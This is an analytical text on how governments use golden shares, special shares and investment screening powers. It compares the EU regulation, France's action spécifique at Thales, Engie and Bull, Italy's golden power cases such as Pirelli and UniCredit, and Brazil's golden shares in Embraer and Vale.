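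The European Parliament voted for amendments to a stricter replacement for the EU's foreign investment screening regulation in May 2025, and negotiations with the member states began that June. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1386* (2026) entered into force in July 2026 and applies from 17 January 2028. Every member state must then have a screening law, but 26 of the 27 already had one and Cyprus was due to follow in April 2026, according to JD Supra's *Update to the EU FDI Screening Regulation*. The larger change is a common list of sectors in which a foreign investor must get approval before completing a purchase that gives it real influence over a company. The list includes arms, semiconductors, election systems, critical infrastructure and companies that develop general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk", the EU's category for the most capable ones.

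A national authority has 45 days for a first review and can then open a deeper investigation. Other governments and the Commission may comment, but the country where the target company is based decides. It should block a deal only if conditions on the purchase, or its other legal powers, would not be enough. The investor has the right to be heard before an adverse decision and to challenge it in court.

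The regulation's preamble repeats the Court's test that any restriction must have a justification, such as a genuine and sufficiently serious threat to a fundamental interest of society. But approval in advance, which the judges had treated with suspicion, is now compulsory in the listed sectors. The reason given is that a foreign owner may gain access to sensitive technology that nobody can later take back. This is a stronger argument for a chip designer than it was for a tobacco company. The rule is also narrower than the old ownership caps, because it applies only to investors from outside the EU and to the European subsidiaries they control.

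That leaves gaps a golden share could fill. Screening under the regulation would not have stopped the Vivo sale, since the buyer was Spanish and the company Brazilian. It also gives a government no say when an existing owner decides to close a plant or move the headquarters.

The regulation also requires a country screening a purchase in one of the listed sectors to notify the other member states and the Commission if a foreign government controls the investor. The preamble lists golden shares among the arrangements that can show such control.

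## How does France combine special shares with state ownership?

France repealed its special share in Elf Aquitaine after losing in the European Court of Justice in 2002, but it kept and later widened the law that allows such shares. Britain often sold everything except a £1 special share, while the French state has more often held a special share alongside a large ordinary stake. The French cases therefore help show what a veto adds when a government already has votes.

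### The *action spécifique*

The French name for a golden share is *action spécifique*. Parliament introduced it in a 1986 privatization law. The current rules are in Article 31-1 of a 2014 ordinance on companies with state shareholders. The PACTE law, a wide-ranging business law of May 2019, extended them. The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court and the government's adviser on draft laws and decrees, sets out the rules in *Protection des intérêts stratégiques dans les entreprises*.

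The government creates the share by issuing a decree that converts one of the state's ordinary shares. It must first notify the company in writing and consult the Conseil d'État, but it does not need a vote by the board or the shareholders. The share's powers come from the decree, so shareholders cannot remove them by amending the company's articles, whereas BAE Systems' articles need careful wording to stop shareholders from deleting the minister's veto. The Conseil d'État describes the French powers as unrelated to the rights that come with owning a share.

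Before the PACTE law, the French government could create a golden share only when it sold part of its own holding and its stake fell below two thirds, half or one third of the capital (Valsemey and Vialle, *Le renforcement des Golden Shares par la Loi Pacte*, 2020). It can now create one without selling anything, in companies that were in the state shareholding agency's portfolio on 1 January 2018 and in listed companies in which the public investment bank Bpifrance held at least 5% on that date. The company must also work in a field covered by France's foreign investment rules, and the government must find the share necessary to protect public order, public health, public security or national defence.

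The fixed date excludes younger companies, so the government could not create a special share by decree in a company founded in 2020 unless that company took over protected assets from one that already had such a share. The special share is therefore an exception to Rapp's argument, in *De l’Etat entrepreneur a l’Etat protecteur*, that the French state's protective role no longer has any limit because any private company may come under it. That argument may be true of investment screening.

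The decree can grant any of four rights. Anyone whose holding passes set thresholds may need the economy minister's approval, and the government can set a separate threshold for foreigners. The state may appoint a nonvoting board member. The minister may oppose the sale, transfer or pledging of certain assets, or a change in how the company operates them, including assets held by subsidiaries. The company may have to supply the information the minister needs to use these powers, such as whether an asset is staying in France.

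PACTE extended the power over assets to cover intangible assets, such as patents, and changes in operating conditions. Valsemey and Vialle doubt that European judges would accept a veto over operating conditions as proportionate. Their doubt seems reasonable, because deciding how a company runs a pipeline is much closer to managing the company than deciding whether it may sell the pipeline.

Elsewhere the text follows the Elf ruling closely. The minister may refuse a share purchase only if it threatens the interests that justified the special share, a limit that the Elf decree lacked. Anyone who buys shares without the required approval cannot vote them until the minister agrees. In a defence company, the buyer must sell the shares within three months, or the state will force a sale and hold the proceeds for the buyer.

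The minister must also review each special share at least every five years. The company can comment on a preliminary assessment, and the final assessment may remove or add rights. This is stricter than Britain's case-by-case approach, although ministers still review their own powers.

### Thales

When the French government put its controlling interest in Thomson-CSF, the defence electronics company now called Thales, up for sale, it decided to keep a special share to prevent the company's break-up, as The Independent's *France to auction stake in Thomson* reported. According to a European Commission merger decision, the economy minister had to approve any substantial change in the capital or voting rights in advance, a state representative sat on the board without a vote, and the state could oppose certain disposals.

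The special share's three rights let the state refuse things but not propose them, although the defence minister told the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, that the share was a means of setting directions for all the company's strategic objectives. Alcatel, the telecoms company that became the main private partner, negotiated vetoes over transactions of a billion francs or more, strategic alliances, and partnerships in technology or industry. These gave it more say over the company's business strategy than the special share gave the state. The state influenced strategy through its ordinary shares, since its holding company Thomson SA remained the largest shareholder.

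By 2019 the state owned 26% of Thales and the aircraft maker Dassault Aviation owned 25%, according to Thales' *Document d’enregistrement universel 2019* (2020). A stake that size gives the state a seat on the board without a special share. Under the general rules in the Conseil d’État's *Sociétés et participations publiques*, a direct stake of more than 10% lets the state appoint a representative with a full vote and propose more directors in proportion to its holding.

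The approval right is more useful. The state and Dassault together owned just over half of Thales, so an outsider could not get a majority unless one of them sold. If Dassault wanted to sell its 25%, the state could not use its votes to stop the sale, but the minister could refuse to approve the buyer. European judges struck down a similar power at Elf, but the one at Thales probably survives under the same treaty exception for arms as the British defence shares.

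### Engie

The special share in the energy company Engie covers the company's assets but not changes in its ownership. It dates from when Engie's predecessor, Gaz de France, was moving out of majority state ownership. A 2006 bill in the Assemblée nationale required the state to keep only a little over a third of the capital and provided for a special share to protect energy supplies.

After losing the Elf case, the government showed the Commission its draft decree before issuing it. According to a letter from the EU commissioner Charlie McCreevy, read out in a debate in the Assemblée nationale (2006), the draft gave the state a right to oppose the sale of strategic assets essential to security of supply. This right is close to the one carried by the Belgian pipeline shares, which the European judges had accepted.

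The government issued the decree on 20 December 2007. ENGIE's *Statuts* (2020) list the resulting special share, one of 2,435,285,011 shares of €1 each. It is meant to protect the "continuity and security" of France's energy supply, and it lets the economy minister oppose the sale of strategic assets or their use as collateral. When Bruno Le Maire, then economy minister, defended the PACTE bill in 2018, he named the assets as the gas transmission pipelines in France and everything connected with gas distribution there. He told parliament that neither Engie nor its subsidiaries could sell them. This slightly overstated the restriction, because the minister may object to a sale but does not have to. His list did not include power stations or foreign businesses.

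The share lets the state block the sale of an Engie pipeline, which it could not easily do with its votes. A holder of more than a third of the votes can block a change to a French company's articles, because that needs a two-thirds majority. But the board normally decides whether to sell a pipeline, and the state's nominees are a minority on Engie's board, which can have up to 22 members.

Neither a blocking minority nor a special share stops a takeover by itself. A 2006 report for the Assemblée nationale argued that a blocking minority would not let the state oppose a bid for Gaz de France, and Engie's special share does not give the minister a veto over bids either. But the minister could use the share to stop a successful bidder from selling or pledging the gas networks, which makes the company less attractive to anyone who wants to break it up.

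### Stakes, double votes and full ownership

The Agence des participations de l'État, the state shareholding agency that the government set up in 2004, manages the ordinary stakes. It holds shares in 88 companies, 11 of them listed, according to a November 2025 opinion by the Sénat, the upper house of parliament. The 88 companies include Thales, Engie, the aircraft engine maker Safran and the warship builder Naval Group.

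Since the Florange law of March 2014, shares in French listed companies carry two votes by default once the same owner has held them in registered form for two years, according to AMAFI, the French financial markets association. If a company has 100 shares and only the state's 24 qualify for double votes, the state has 48 of 124 votes, or about 39%. Other long-term owners get double votes too, so the real effect is usually smaller. In August 2018 the state had 23.64% of Engie's capital and 34.79% of the votes, according to Enerdata, an energy research firm.

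At that time the law required the state to keep a third of Engie's votes, apart from temporary exceptions, and the double votes let it do so with less than a quarter of the capital. PACTE removed the requirement. In its impact study, which Valsemey and Vialle quote, the government argued that special shares could spare the state from tying up public money in strategic companies merely to protect their assets. This is the best argument for the French special share, because the Engie share protects the French gas network whether the state owns 24% of the company or almost none of it. But the state has been slow to act on it, and the Sénat still listed Engie in the agency's portfolio in 2025.

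The French state also uses shareholder agreements. In June 2013 it signed one with EADS, now Airbus, that commits them to act together as shareholders of Dassault Aviation for 90 years, according to a defence ministry answer to the Assemblée nationale. Such an agreement requires the other shareholder's consent, whereas the state can create a special share by decree.

The state can also send a government commissioner, an official who attends board meetings and explains government policy but has no vote. The 2006 report recommended both a commissioner and a special share for Gaz de France. The Conseil d'État now advises against using both in the same company, because the combination could cause problems under EU law.

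The state owns all of EDF, the electricity company that runs France's nuclear power stations. It bought out the remaining private shareholders and took the company off the stock market in 2023. As the only shareholder, it can replace the board and set the strategy, but it also has to cover any losses. A special share would give it no extra power unless it began to sell its shares.

### Bull

Bull, a subsidiary of the French IT company Atos, builds supercomputers, including machines used for France's nuclear deterrent. When Atos ran into severe debt problems, the state wanted protection before new owners or creditors could decide Bull's future. Atos seems to have fallen outside both groups of companies covered by the PACTE law, which would explain why the government negotiated a preference share instead of issuing a decree.

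Bull issued a preferred share to the French state on 8 November 2024, under an agreement announced on 26 June. According to Atos' *Bull SA issues preferred share to the French State* (2024), the state received seats on Bull's governing bodies, without votes "at this stage", and the right to authorize certain decisions in advance, to protect what the agreement calls "sovereign sensitive activities".

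The share also gave the state a right to buy those activities, while an ordinary veto only lets a minister refuse a sale. The right applied whenever an outsider acquired 10% of Atos or Bull, or any multiple of 10%, and the parties could not reasonably agree on how to protect national interests. French investors could trigger it too, whereas France's investment screening applies only to foreign investors and companies under foreign control.

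On 25 November, 17 days after Bull issued the share, Atos (2024) announced that the state had made a non-binding offer of €500 million for all of its advanced computing business, rising to €625 million if the business met later targets. An earlier offer had also covered cybersecurity products and "mission-critical systems", which Atos now said it would put up for sale separately. Atos gave the state exclusive negotiating rights until 31 May 2025 and was to receive a first payment of €150 million when the two sides signed.

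Atos and the French state signed the deal on 31 July 2025, at a lower price of up to €410 million. Atos (2026) announced the completion of the sale on 31 March 2026 for up to €404 million, of which €104 million depended on later results. The price fell slightly because the sale left out zData, a data consultancy. The business had revenue of about €0.7 billion in 2025 and, according to The Brussels Times' *French Government completes buyout of Atos’ strategic operations*, employed around 3,000 people. The state became Bull's sole shareholder.

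The preference share therefore protected Bull for almost 17 months while the two sides agreed on a price. Atos was shrinking fast. It reported about 82,000 employees when Bull issued the share and about 61,000 when the sale closed. The state bought Bull by ordinary negotiation, and the announcement of the completed sale does not mention using the purchase right. The share probably helped mainly by preventing anyone else from buying the supercomputer business, or building up a large stake in Atos, without dealing with the state first.

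The same feature may have helped the state as a buyer. The guaranteed part of the price fell from €500 million in the November 2024 offer to €300 million at the signing. Atos needed cash, which would have weakened its bargaining position anyway, and the business may have lost value or changed in scope. But a seller is unlikely to get the best price from a buyer that can veto rival bidders. A government that holds a special share and then bids for the company has a conflict of interest, and the other shareholders bear the cost.

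The state could already keep Bull out of foreign hands through its preference share and investment screening. Buying the company also let it decide what Bull would do next and pay for it. Alexis Zajdenweber, head of the state shareholding agency, the Agence des participations de l’État, wrote in its *Rapport d’activité 2023* that the state has a role where private investors cannot or will not invest. A veto is not much use in a company that private investors cannot or will not fund, as the British government also found at British Steel.

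### What the auditors found

France's public auditor, the Cour des comptes, has repeatedly criticized how the state manages its holdings. According to a summary by Theatrum Belli, a military affairs site, the auditors used their 2013 report on defence companies, *Les faiblesses de l'État actionnaire d'entreprises industrielles de défense*, to ask the state for a clear policy on protecting the companies' independence and keeping their activities in France. They also wanted the shareholding agency and the defence procurement agency to work together more formally, so that the state took one position on company boards. A veto is also hard to use well if the two agencies disagree about its purpose.

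Le Maire, then an opposition MP, asked the defence minister about the report in 2013. In 2018, as a minister, he promoted stronger special shares.

A broader audit, the Cour des comptes' *L'État actionnaire* (2017), counted almost 1,800 direct public holdings worth about €100 billion. It found that the state had made notable progress in governing them but that shortcomings persisted.

The cost has grown since then. The shareholding account was due to spend €5.4 billion in 2026, according to the Sénat. The 2025 budget included more than €2.5 billion for new share purchases and similar operations that the government kept confidential, mainly to defend strategic interests. The finance committee's rapporteur complained to the Assemblée nationale that MPs could not cast an informed vote on the money. By contrast, another Sénat opinion reports that the state paid €20 in February 2025 for a preference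 share in Roxel, which makes missile propulsion systems.

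## How does Italy block takeovers without owning a share?

The Italian government can veto a takeover, or attach conditions to it, without owning any part of the company. This "golden power" comes from a statute and covers companies with important assets in sectors the law treats as strategic, even if the state never owned them. Italy introduced it in 2012 to replace a golden share the European Commission had decided to challenge in court.

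### From golden share to golden power

Italy's golden share was a clause in a company's articles. Under a 1994 law, the state had to add special powers for the treasury minister to the articles of certain companies before giving up control of them. The law covered defence, transport, telecoms, energy and other public services. Maccarrone (2020) writes that the minister could reject large shareholdings and shareholder agreements, veto important resolutions and appoint board members. The state did not need to keep any shares, according to Osservatorio CPI, a public finance research centre in Milan.

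In its later form, the clause let the minister oppose any purchase of 5% or more of the capital, and any pact among shareholders who together held that much, if it might harm the state's "vital interests". *Golden Power* (2023), Zaottini's analysis for the Italian Senate, explains that the Commission thought this power hurt cross-border investors disproportionately. The clause was as vague as France's earlier decree on Elf.

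The European Court of Justice had ruled against Italy's special powers twice, in 2000 and 2009. The Commission opened a new case later in 2009 and decided in November 2011 to take Italy back to the Court. Four months later, Mario Monti's government issued Decree-Law 21. The preamble to the *Decreto-legge 15 marzo 2012, n. 21* (2012) cites the Commission's case as the reason for urgency. A decree-law takes effect at once but lapses unless parliament approves it within 60 days, and parliament approved this one in May.

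### How a case proceeds

The law first covered defence, national security, energy, transport and communications. In these sectors the government can veto a company's own decisions, such as a merger or the transfer of a network. It can also oppose the purchase of a stake or allow it with conditions.

The company or the buyer must notify the prime minister's office, generally within ten days of the decision or purchase. Officials from the ministries then examine the case together and may question other companies, such as the defence group Leonardo, which buys from many of the firms involved. If they agree unanimously that the government does not need to act, they can close the case themselves. Otherwise the responsible ministry makes a proposal and the cabinet decides. The government has 45 days to act, not counting pauses for information requests. If it does nothing, the deal can go ahead.

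The cabinet is supposed to veto a deal only when imposing conditions on it would not remove the danger. Typical conditions require a company to keep supplying the Italian state, protect its know-how or report regularly to a ministry. Many repeat promises the parties have offered. The cabinet vetoed two of the deals notified in 2025. In August, to protect supplies, it stopped the American company Nuburu from acquiring 70% of Tekne, which makes military vehicles. In December it stopped XINGR Holdings of Singapore from buying 45% of Exsemicon, which makes electronic boards, partly because conditions would have been hard to monitor.

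A company that fails to notify the government risks a fine of up to twice the value of the transaction, and decisions taken in breach of the rules are void. In 2018 the government fined the telephone company TIM for not reporting that the French media group Vivendi had become its dominant shareholder. An administrative court in Rome upheld the fine in May 2025, and TIM appealed. In the court's view, control had changed, even without a takeover bid, because Vivendi had been able to elect two thirds of TIM's directors.

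### From defence to AI and banks

In 2019 the government extended the law to contracts for 5G mobile networks, so it could intervene even when a telephone company was only buying equipment. It expanded the law much further in April 2020, during the pandemic, because it feared that foreign investors would buy weakened companies cheaply. It added the sectors listed in the EU's 2019 screening regulation, including AI, semiconductors, robotics, cybersecurity, health, food and data. It also added banks and insurers, and extended the rules to buyers from other EU countries that acquire control, according to the advisory firm Andersen (2026). A 2022 law replaced these emergency measures with a permanent regime.

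The growth in notifications closely follows these changes. The counts below come from the yearly report to parliament by the prime minister's office (Presidenza del Consiglio dei ministri, *Relazione annuale alle Camere in materia di poteri speciali sugli assetti societari*, 2026).

| Year | Defence and national security | 5G | Other sectors | All notifications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
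| 2015 | 7 | 0 | 11 | 18 |
| 2016 | 8 | 0 | 6 | 14 |
| 2017 | 19 | 0 | 11 | 30 |
| 2018 | 26 | 0 | 20 | 46 |
| 2019 | 31 | 14 | 38 | 83 |
| 2020 | 37 | 19 | 286 | 342 |
| 2021 | 51 | 20 | 425 | 496 |
| 2022 | 71 | 18 | 519 | 608 |
| 2023 | 55 | 14 | 508 | 577 |
| 2024 | 102 | 19 | 539 | 660 |
| 2025 | 154 | 26 | 723 | 903 |

The government rarely uses the power. In 2025, besides the two vetoes, it attached conditions to 44 of the 903 notifications, and 15 of those 44 were 5G plans. The Presidenza del Consiglio dei ministri's *Relazione al Parlamento in materia di esercizio dei poteri speciali* (2022) counts 18 uses outside 5G in 2021. *L'economia italiana è condizionata dai servizi segreti*, in the magazine MOW, quotes the intelligence services as counting three vetoes and 33 sets of conditions among 577 notifications, the official total for 2023.

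Almost half of the 2025 notifications, 443 of them, fell outside the law's scope. Companies file to be safe because the penalty for wrongly failing to notify is heavy. Assonime (2025), the association of Italian joint-stock companies, wants to cut these filings by exempting many deals between Italian or EU companies. Since 2022, companies have been able to ask the government for an opinion before submitting a full notification, and 178 did so in 2025, but the number of full notifications still rose by 37% that year.

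### Chips, 5G equipment and tyres

On 31 March 2021 Mario Draghi's cabinet stopped Shenzhen Investment Holdings, a Chinese company, from buying 70% of LPE, a Milan firm that makes equipment for producing semiconductors. Draghi said semiconductors were strategically important, according to Business Recorder's *Italy vetoes takeover of semiconductor firm by Chinese company Shenzhen*. ASM International, a Dutch maker of chip equipment, bought LPE the following year.

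The government has mostly attached conditions to 5G purchases rather than blocking them. In October 2020, however, it blocked the operator Fastweb from buying equipment for its core network from the Chinese company Huawei. In May 2021 it let Vodafone use Huawei equipment in its 5G radio network but, according to press reports, restricted remote repairs by Huawei. Since 2022 operators have had to submit a yearly purchasing plan instead of each contract. The rules apply to buyers of any nationality, and the government has 30 days to decide, or up to 100 in complex cases, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs. In 2025 the government mostly renewed the conditions it had set on earlier plans. The official summaries name the operators but not their suppliers, so readers cannot tell which conditions still concern Huawei.

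The tyre maker Pirelli shows how much the government can do with conditions alone. Pirelli's largest shareholder until July 2026 was Sinochem, a chemicals group controlled by the Chinese state. In 2023 Sinochem tried to reduce the influence of Camfin, the holding company of Pirelli's long-time chief executive, Marco Tronchetti Provera. That June the government barred Sinochem from influencing how Pirelli was run. It was concerned about the Cyber Tyre, whose sensors collect data on the vehicle, its location and the condition of the road, as Il Post's *Il governo ha esercitato di nuovo il “golden power” su Pirelli* (2026) explains.

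By 2026 the American market had become a second reason to intervene. The United States was restricting Chinese technology in cars, and Pirelli feared for its sales there. Sinochem offered to put its votes in a trust for three years, but the American administration considered this insufficient, according to QuiFinanza's *Golden Power su Pirelli, il socio cinese minaccia azioni legali*. Talks about cutting Sinochem's stake to 10% failed over the price. Camfin then said it would not renew its shareholder agreement with Sinochem, which gave the Italian government an occasion to intervene again.

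Sinochem held 34% of Pirelli's shares and had eight of its 15 directors, but Italy's order of 9 April 2026 allowed it to nominate only three, two of them independent. None of the three may be chair or chief executive. The conditions apply for as long as the stake stays above 9.99% (Teleborsa, *Pirelli, golden power in vigore finché Marco Polo resterà sopra il 9,99%*, 2026). Sinochem must also notify the government before transferring shares, and may not transfer them to buyers linked to the Chinese state (Fonte and Piovaccari, *Italy tightens grip on Pirelli with curbs on Sinochem stake*, 2026).

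Sinochem's side called the measures discriminatory and went to the administrative court in June (Zapponini, *La Cina non molla Pirelli*, 2026). At the end of July it sold 14% of Pirelli for €987 million to Lumina Crown, an investment company founded by the Czech arms manufacturer Michal Strnad. That left it with 20.1%, behind Camfin's 26.5%, and the conditions still apply (Zapponini, *Pirelli torna italiana*, 2026). In September the government issued a separate order to protect Pirelli's defence work with a company called Abet HTS, and Pirelli (2026) welcomed it.

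The data that Pirelli's tyres collect is a plausible security concern. But the government's order also took control of the board away from the largest shareholder without compensation and in practice handed it to Camfin, which had asked for restrictions. BAE Systems' articles of association also limit foreign votes, but investors can read the limit before they buy. Chinese investors had owned a large part of Pirelli for years before the government limited how many directors they could nominate.

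### UniCredit and Banco BPM

UniCredit, one of Italy's largest banks, offered in November 2024 to buy its Milan rival Banco BPM by exchanging shares. No foreign buyer was involved, but the golden power covers large banks whoever buys them. On 18 April 2025 the government approved the bid subject to several conditions:

- UniCredit had to keep the ratio of loans to deposits unchanged for five years.
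- It could not reduce the two banks' lending to large projects, with no end date.
- Anima, Banco BPM's fund manager, had to keep the same weight of Italian securities in its investments.
- UniCredit had to end its business in Russia within nine months.

The Russian condition is recognisably about security. The others are meant to keep Italian savings in the Italian economy, which is closer to economic policy, and the European Court rejects economic policy as a justification. The government's lawyers therefore had to link these conditions to security, and on 12 July 2025 the administrative court in Rome largely accepted their argument. It agreed that a government may not use the golden power for merely economic reasons, but held that protecting national savings and credit to families and small firms could be a matter of security.

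The court annulled only the timing of two conditions. It found that the government had not done the analysis to justify imposing the loan ratio for five years, and that the restriction on project lending was unlawful because it had no end date. The government could set new periods.

Two days later the Commission, which had already cleared the merger on competition grounds, told Italy that the conditions might breach EU merger law. UniCredit withdrew its bid on 22 July, complaining of uncertainty about the golden power. In November the Commission sent Italy a letter of formal notice, the first step towards a court case. Italy replied with a decree-law that became Law 4 of January 2026. BonelliErede's *Golden Power reform in the financial sector* (2026) explains that the government now has to wait until the EU authorities have finished reviewing a financial deal.

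That changes the order of decisions but leaves open the main question of whether a government can direct a bank's lending in the name of security. UniCredit dropped its appeal in April 2026, so no higher Italian court will settle it in this case. Official statistics list the bid as allowed with conditions, so a count of vetoes leaves it out.

### Compared with a golden share

A golden share protects one company, and the government has to obtain it before a threat arises, while Italy's golden power covers startups as well as former state monopolies. It can also apply when nobody is buying a company. In 2024 the government vetoed a plan by the startup Manta Aircraft to develop an aircraft in a joint venture in China, and Italy's highest administrative court, the Consiglio di Stato, upheld the veto in March 2026, according to the law firm Advant Nctm. In December 2025 the government set conditions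 on a licence that Leonardo was granting to the EU and the European Space Agency.

A golden share is broader in one respect, because its holder can veto any action on its list, such as moving the headquarters, whenever it comes up, while the Italian government can intervene only in the kinds of transaction the statute mentions. In December 2025 the Consiglio di Stato annulled conditions on the software company Cedacri, whose shares had been pledged to lenders, because the owner kept the voting rights unless the company defaulted. The judges interpreted the law strictly, partly to avoid a conflict with EU rules.

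Italy's system is more transparent than Britain's in some ways and less in others. Anyone can read a British company's articles of association and see what the minister may block, while an Italian company often has to file to learn whether the law covers it. But Italy publishes a yearly account of each use of its powers, with the parties and a brief reason, whereas the British Treasury could not say for certain how often ministers had used their special shares in a single year. Italy keeps the case files closed, and in January 2025 the Consiglio di Stato refused a regional councillor access to the papers on why the government had allowed a hospital to change owners.

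Companies can challenge the cabinet's decisions in court and win, as the Cedacri and UniCredit rulings show. Judges look for missing reasons, factual errors and plainly illogical decisions, but leave the judgment about national security to the cabinet. Assonime has proposed a stronger duty to give reasons, which would give the courts more to examine. In Assonime's *Il golden power nell'età della competizione globale* (2026), the former undersecretary who handled these cases under Draghi argues that Italy will continue to need the power.

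How quickly the courts rule matters as much to a bidder as the standard of review they apply. The Consiglio di Stato rejected the challenges to the 2017 conditions on TIM and Vivendi only in May 2025. UniCredit got its first ruling within three months and withdrew its bid ten days later.

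## What did Brazil's golden shares in Embraer and Vale achieve?

Brazil still holds all its golden shares, whereas Italy replaced its own with a statute. The Brazilian federal government has one in the aircraft maker Embraer, which it privatized in 1994, and 12 special shares in the mining company Vale, which it privatized in 1997. The Embraer share helped the government change a takeover plan by Boeing. The Vale shares did not help President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's government when it tried to influence the choice of Vale's chief executive in 2023 and 2024.

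### The two lists

Embraer's *By-Laws* give the government a veto over:

- changing the company's name or corporate purpose
- changing or using its logo
- creating or changing military programs, whether or not Brazil takes part in them
- training others in technology for military programs
- stopping the supply of spare parts for military aircraft
- transferring control of the company
- changing the golden share's rights or the rules that protect them, including the voting limits.

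No shareholder or group may cast votes on more than 5% of the company's shares. Foreign shareholders together may cast at most two thirds as many votes as the Brazilians present. If Brazilian shareholders cast 300 million votes at a meeting, foreign shareholders can cast at most 200 million, or 40% of the total, even if they own most of the company.

During the Boeing talks, anyone who reached 35% of Embraer's shares also had to ask the government to approve an offer for the whole company. Advocacia-Geral da União's *Emenda ao Pedido de Suspensão de Liminar* (2018), a court filing by the federal government's lawyers, quotes the rule. The government had full discretion to refuse, and if it did, the buyer had 30 days to sell everything above the limit. European judges struck down a similarly open-ended power at Elf.

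Vale's *By-Laws* (2026) protect different things. The government can veto:

- changing the company's name
- moving its head office
- changing its corporate purpose as far as mining is concerned
- winding the company up
- selling or closing any part of its iron ore system, meaning the deposits and mines, the railways, and the ports
- changing the rights of any class of shares, or the list itself.

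The fifth item covers only iron ore, so Vale could apparently sell a copper or nickel mine without asking.

The government can elect one of Embraer's nine to eleven directors. Its special shares in Vale carry one vote each at shareholders' meetings, but normally none in board elections. They also let the government choose one member of the fiscal council, a separate body that monitors the company's management and accounts.

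At both companies, the government's silence counts as consent. When Embraer's board approves something on the list, the chairman notifies the government's director, and the government has 30 days to object. If the matter also needs a shareholders' vote, the government has a second chance to object then. Vale must give 15 days' notice of a shareholders' meeting, and the government's absence or abstention counts as approval. At BAE Systems, silence has the opposite effect. The Brazilian rule keeps slow officials from holding up company decisions, but the government can lose the chance to veto a decision through inattention.

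Koslinski's University of Brasília law thesis, *Poder de veto e golden shares* (2021), found no veto in the minutes of either company's shareholders' meetings from 2017 to April 2021. It could have missed a veto at Embraer, where the government can object before a matter reaches the shareholders. But the government publicly announced that it would not use its veto on the most important decision of those years, which concerned Boeing.

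### Boeing's offer for Embraer

Talks between Boeing and Embraer became public in December 2017. President Michel Temer said the government could use its golden share to block foreign control, according to Reuters' *Boeing seeks to salve Brazil concerns over Embraer approach*.

Boeing first wanted to buy all of Embraer, and the government rejected the idea within weeks. Reuters' *Boeing willing to preserve Brazil's 'golden share' in Embraer deal* reports, citing unnamed people close to the talks, that officials feared Washington would have the final say over Brazilian defence programs and over technology developed in Brazil, such as air-traffic control systems. The air force, which was paying to develop Embraer's KC-390 military transport aircraft, resisted most. The finance ministry and the state development bank BNDES, which owned 5% of Embraer, supported a deal.

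Boeing offered to leave the golden share in place, but its sources thought this might not be enough. Their doubt is understandable, because the share would have let the government block only certain decisions while Boeing ran the company day to day.

Officials pushed for a joint venture limited to commercial aircraft, an idea Boeing had dismissed as too inflexible. One official predicted that Boeing would give in, because Airbus had taken over Bombardier's rival CSeries jets and Boeing had "no other possible partner". In July 2018 Boeing and Embraer announced a preliminary agreement along the lines the government wanted. A new company, owned 80% by Boeing and 20% by Embraer, would take over Embraer's commercial aircraft business. The defence and executive jet businesses would stay with Embraer, where the golden share would still apply.

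The new company would have no golden share. Embraer could block a few of its decisions, including moving existing operations or its domicile out of Brazil, according to BloombergQuint's *Embraer to have limited blocking power in Boeing joint venture*. But Boeing would have full operational control, and Embraer's one board member would have no vote.

Metalworkers' unions argued in court that the government was legally obliged to veto the deal because it transferred control to foreigners and affected military programs. A federal judge in São Paulo saw no legal basis for such an obligation, but he thought that moving the business to a company without a golden share might amount to giving up the government's rights. He suspended the deal twice in December 2018, and higher judges overturned both orders within days.

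The government had asked for the second order to be lifted. Its legal office, the Advocacia-Geral da União, argued that the veto was a discretionary decision involving matters far beyond law, and that judges lacked the expertise to supervise it. An appeals judge had already accepted a similar argument. The European Court of Justice takes nearly the opposite view of such discretion.

The veto also may not have covered the final deal. Unlike Rolls-Royce's articles, Embraer's list has no item on selling part of the business, and Embraer would have had the same shareholders after the sale. The government had a stronger claim to a veto over a second joint venture, for the KC-390, because that was plainly a military program. Nobody tested whether the veto applied, because the companies had agreed to wait for the government's approval before signing.

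By then Boeing was to pay $4.2 billion for its 80%, reportedly about 10% more than its first offer, according to *Embraer, Boeing deal approved by the new Brazilian government* (Campbell, 2019). Embraer would own 51% of the KC-390 venture and Boeing 49%.

When Jair Bolsonaro became president on 1 January 2019, he had to decide whether to veto Boeing's deal with Embraer. On 4 January he expressed concern about the possible sale of Embraer's remaining 20%, saying that "in five years everything could be passed to the other side", and Embraer's shares fell by more than 4% that afternoon, as Gazeta's *Após declarações de Bolsonaro, ações da Embraer têm forte queda* reported. On 10 January the government announced that it would not use its veto. The deal still let Boeing buy the remaining 20% after five years, according to AIN's *Brazil’s Government Greenlights Embraer-Boeing Deal* (2019), so Bolsonaro's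 objection does not seem to have changed the terms.

Campbell reports that the companies had promised in return to respect the golden share, continue the current defence projects, keep making existing aircraft models in Brazil and maintain the number of jobs there. The government could not have used the golden share to enforce the promises about factories and jobs in the new company. BP's assurances over Britoil were better protected, because the British government kept its special share in Britoil.

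Embraer's shareholders approved the deal in February 2019 with 96.8% of the valid votes, according to Boeing (2019). Boeing withdrew on 25 April 2020, as the pandemic grounded airlines. It said Embraer had not met the conditions for closing, while Embraer blamed Boeing's financial problems and began arbitration. The case ended in 2024, when Embraer said Boeing would pay it $150 million, less than 4% of the agreed price (Reuters, 2024).

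Two days after the withdrawal, Bolsonaro said the government might negotiate with another buyer. "I have the golden share, it's mine, I sign", he told reporters, according to Gazeta's *Bolsonaro afirma que Embraer poderá negociar venda com outra empresa*. The share belongs to the federal government and does not let it sell Embraer's business, but the remark shows that a president may come to see the share as a personal power to make deals.

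The golden share's main achievement was to stop Boeing from buying Embraer's defence business. The sequence of events supports this fairly well, since Boeing wanted the whole company, the government refused, and Boeing settled for a part. The air force would have had some influence anyway as a major customer that was financing the KC-390, but it could not have stopped shareholders from selling. The drawback was that the deal would have split a company whose engineers worked on both civil and military aircraft. In early 2018 neither the government nor the companies had wanted a complete split, and the air force had opposed any split at all.

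Embraer has since done well on its own. BBC's *Embraer vive 'oportunidade rara' para desafiar Airbus e Boeing, diz 'The Economist'* (2026) describes "extraordinary years" and speculation that the company may start making larger aircraft. The golden share had little to do with that, because the government had approved the sale to Boeing, which then withdrew.

### Who chooses Vale's chief executive?

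Lula's disagreements with Vale go back to his first presidency, from 2003 to 2010. According to an account that Koslinski quotes, he thought the company should build steel mills in Brazil instead of just mining and exporting ore. The special shares did not let him require this, since they can only stop Vale from abandoning its iron ore business.

The golden shares also don't help the government choose Vale's management. Vale's board appoints and removes the chief executive, and the golden shares normally carry no vote on who sits on the board. The veto list covers neither decision.

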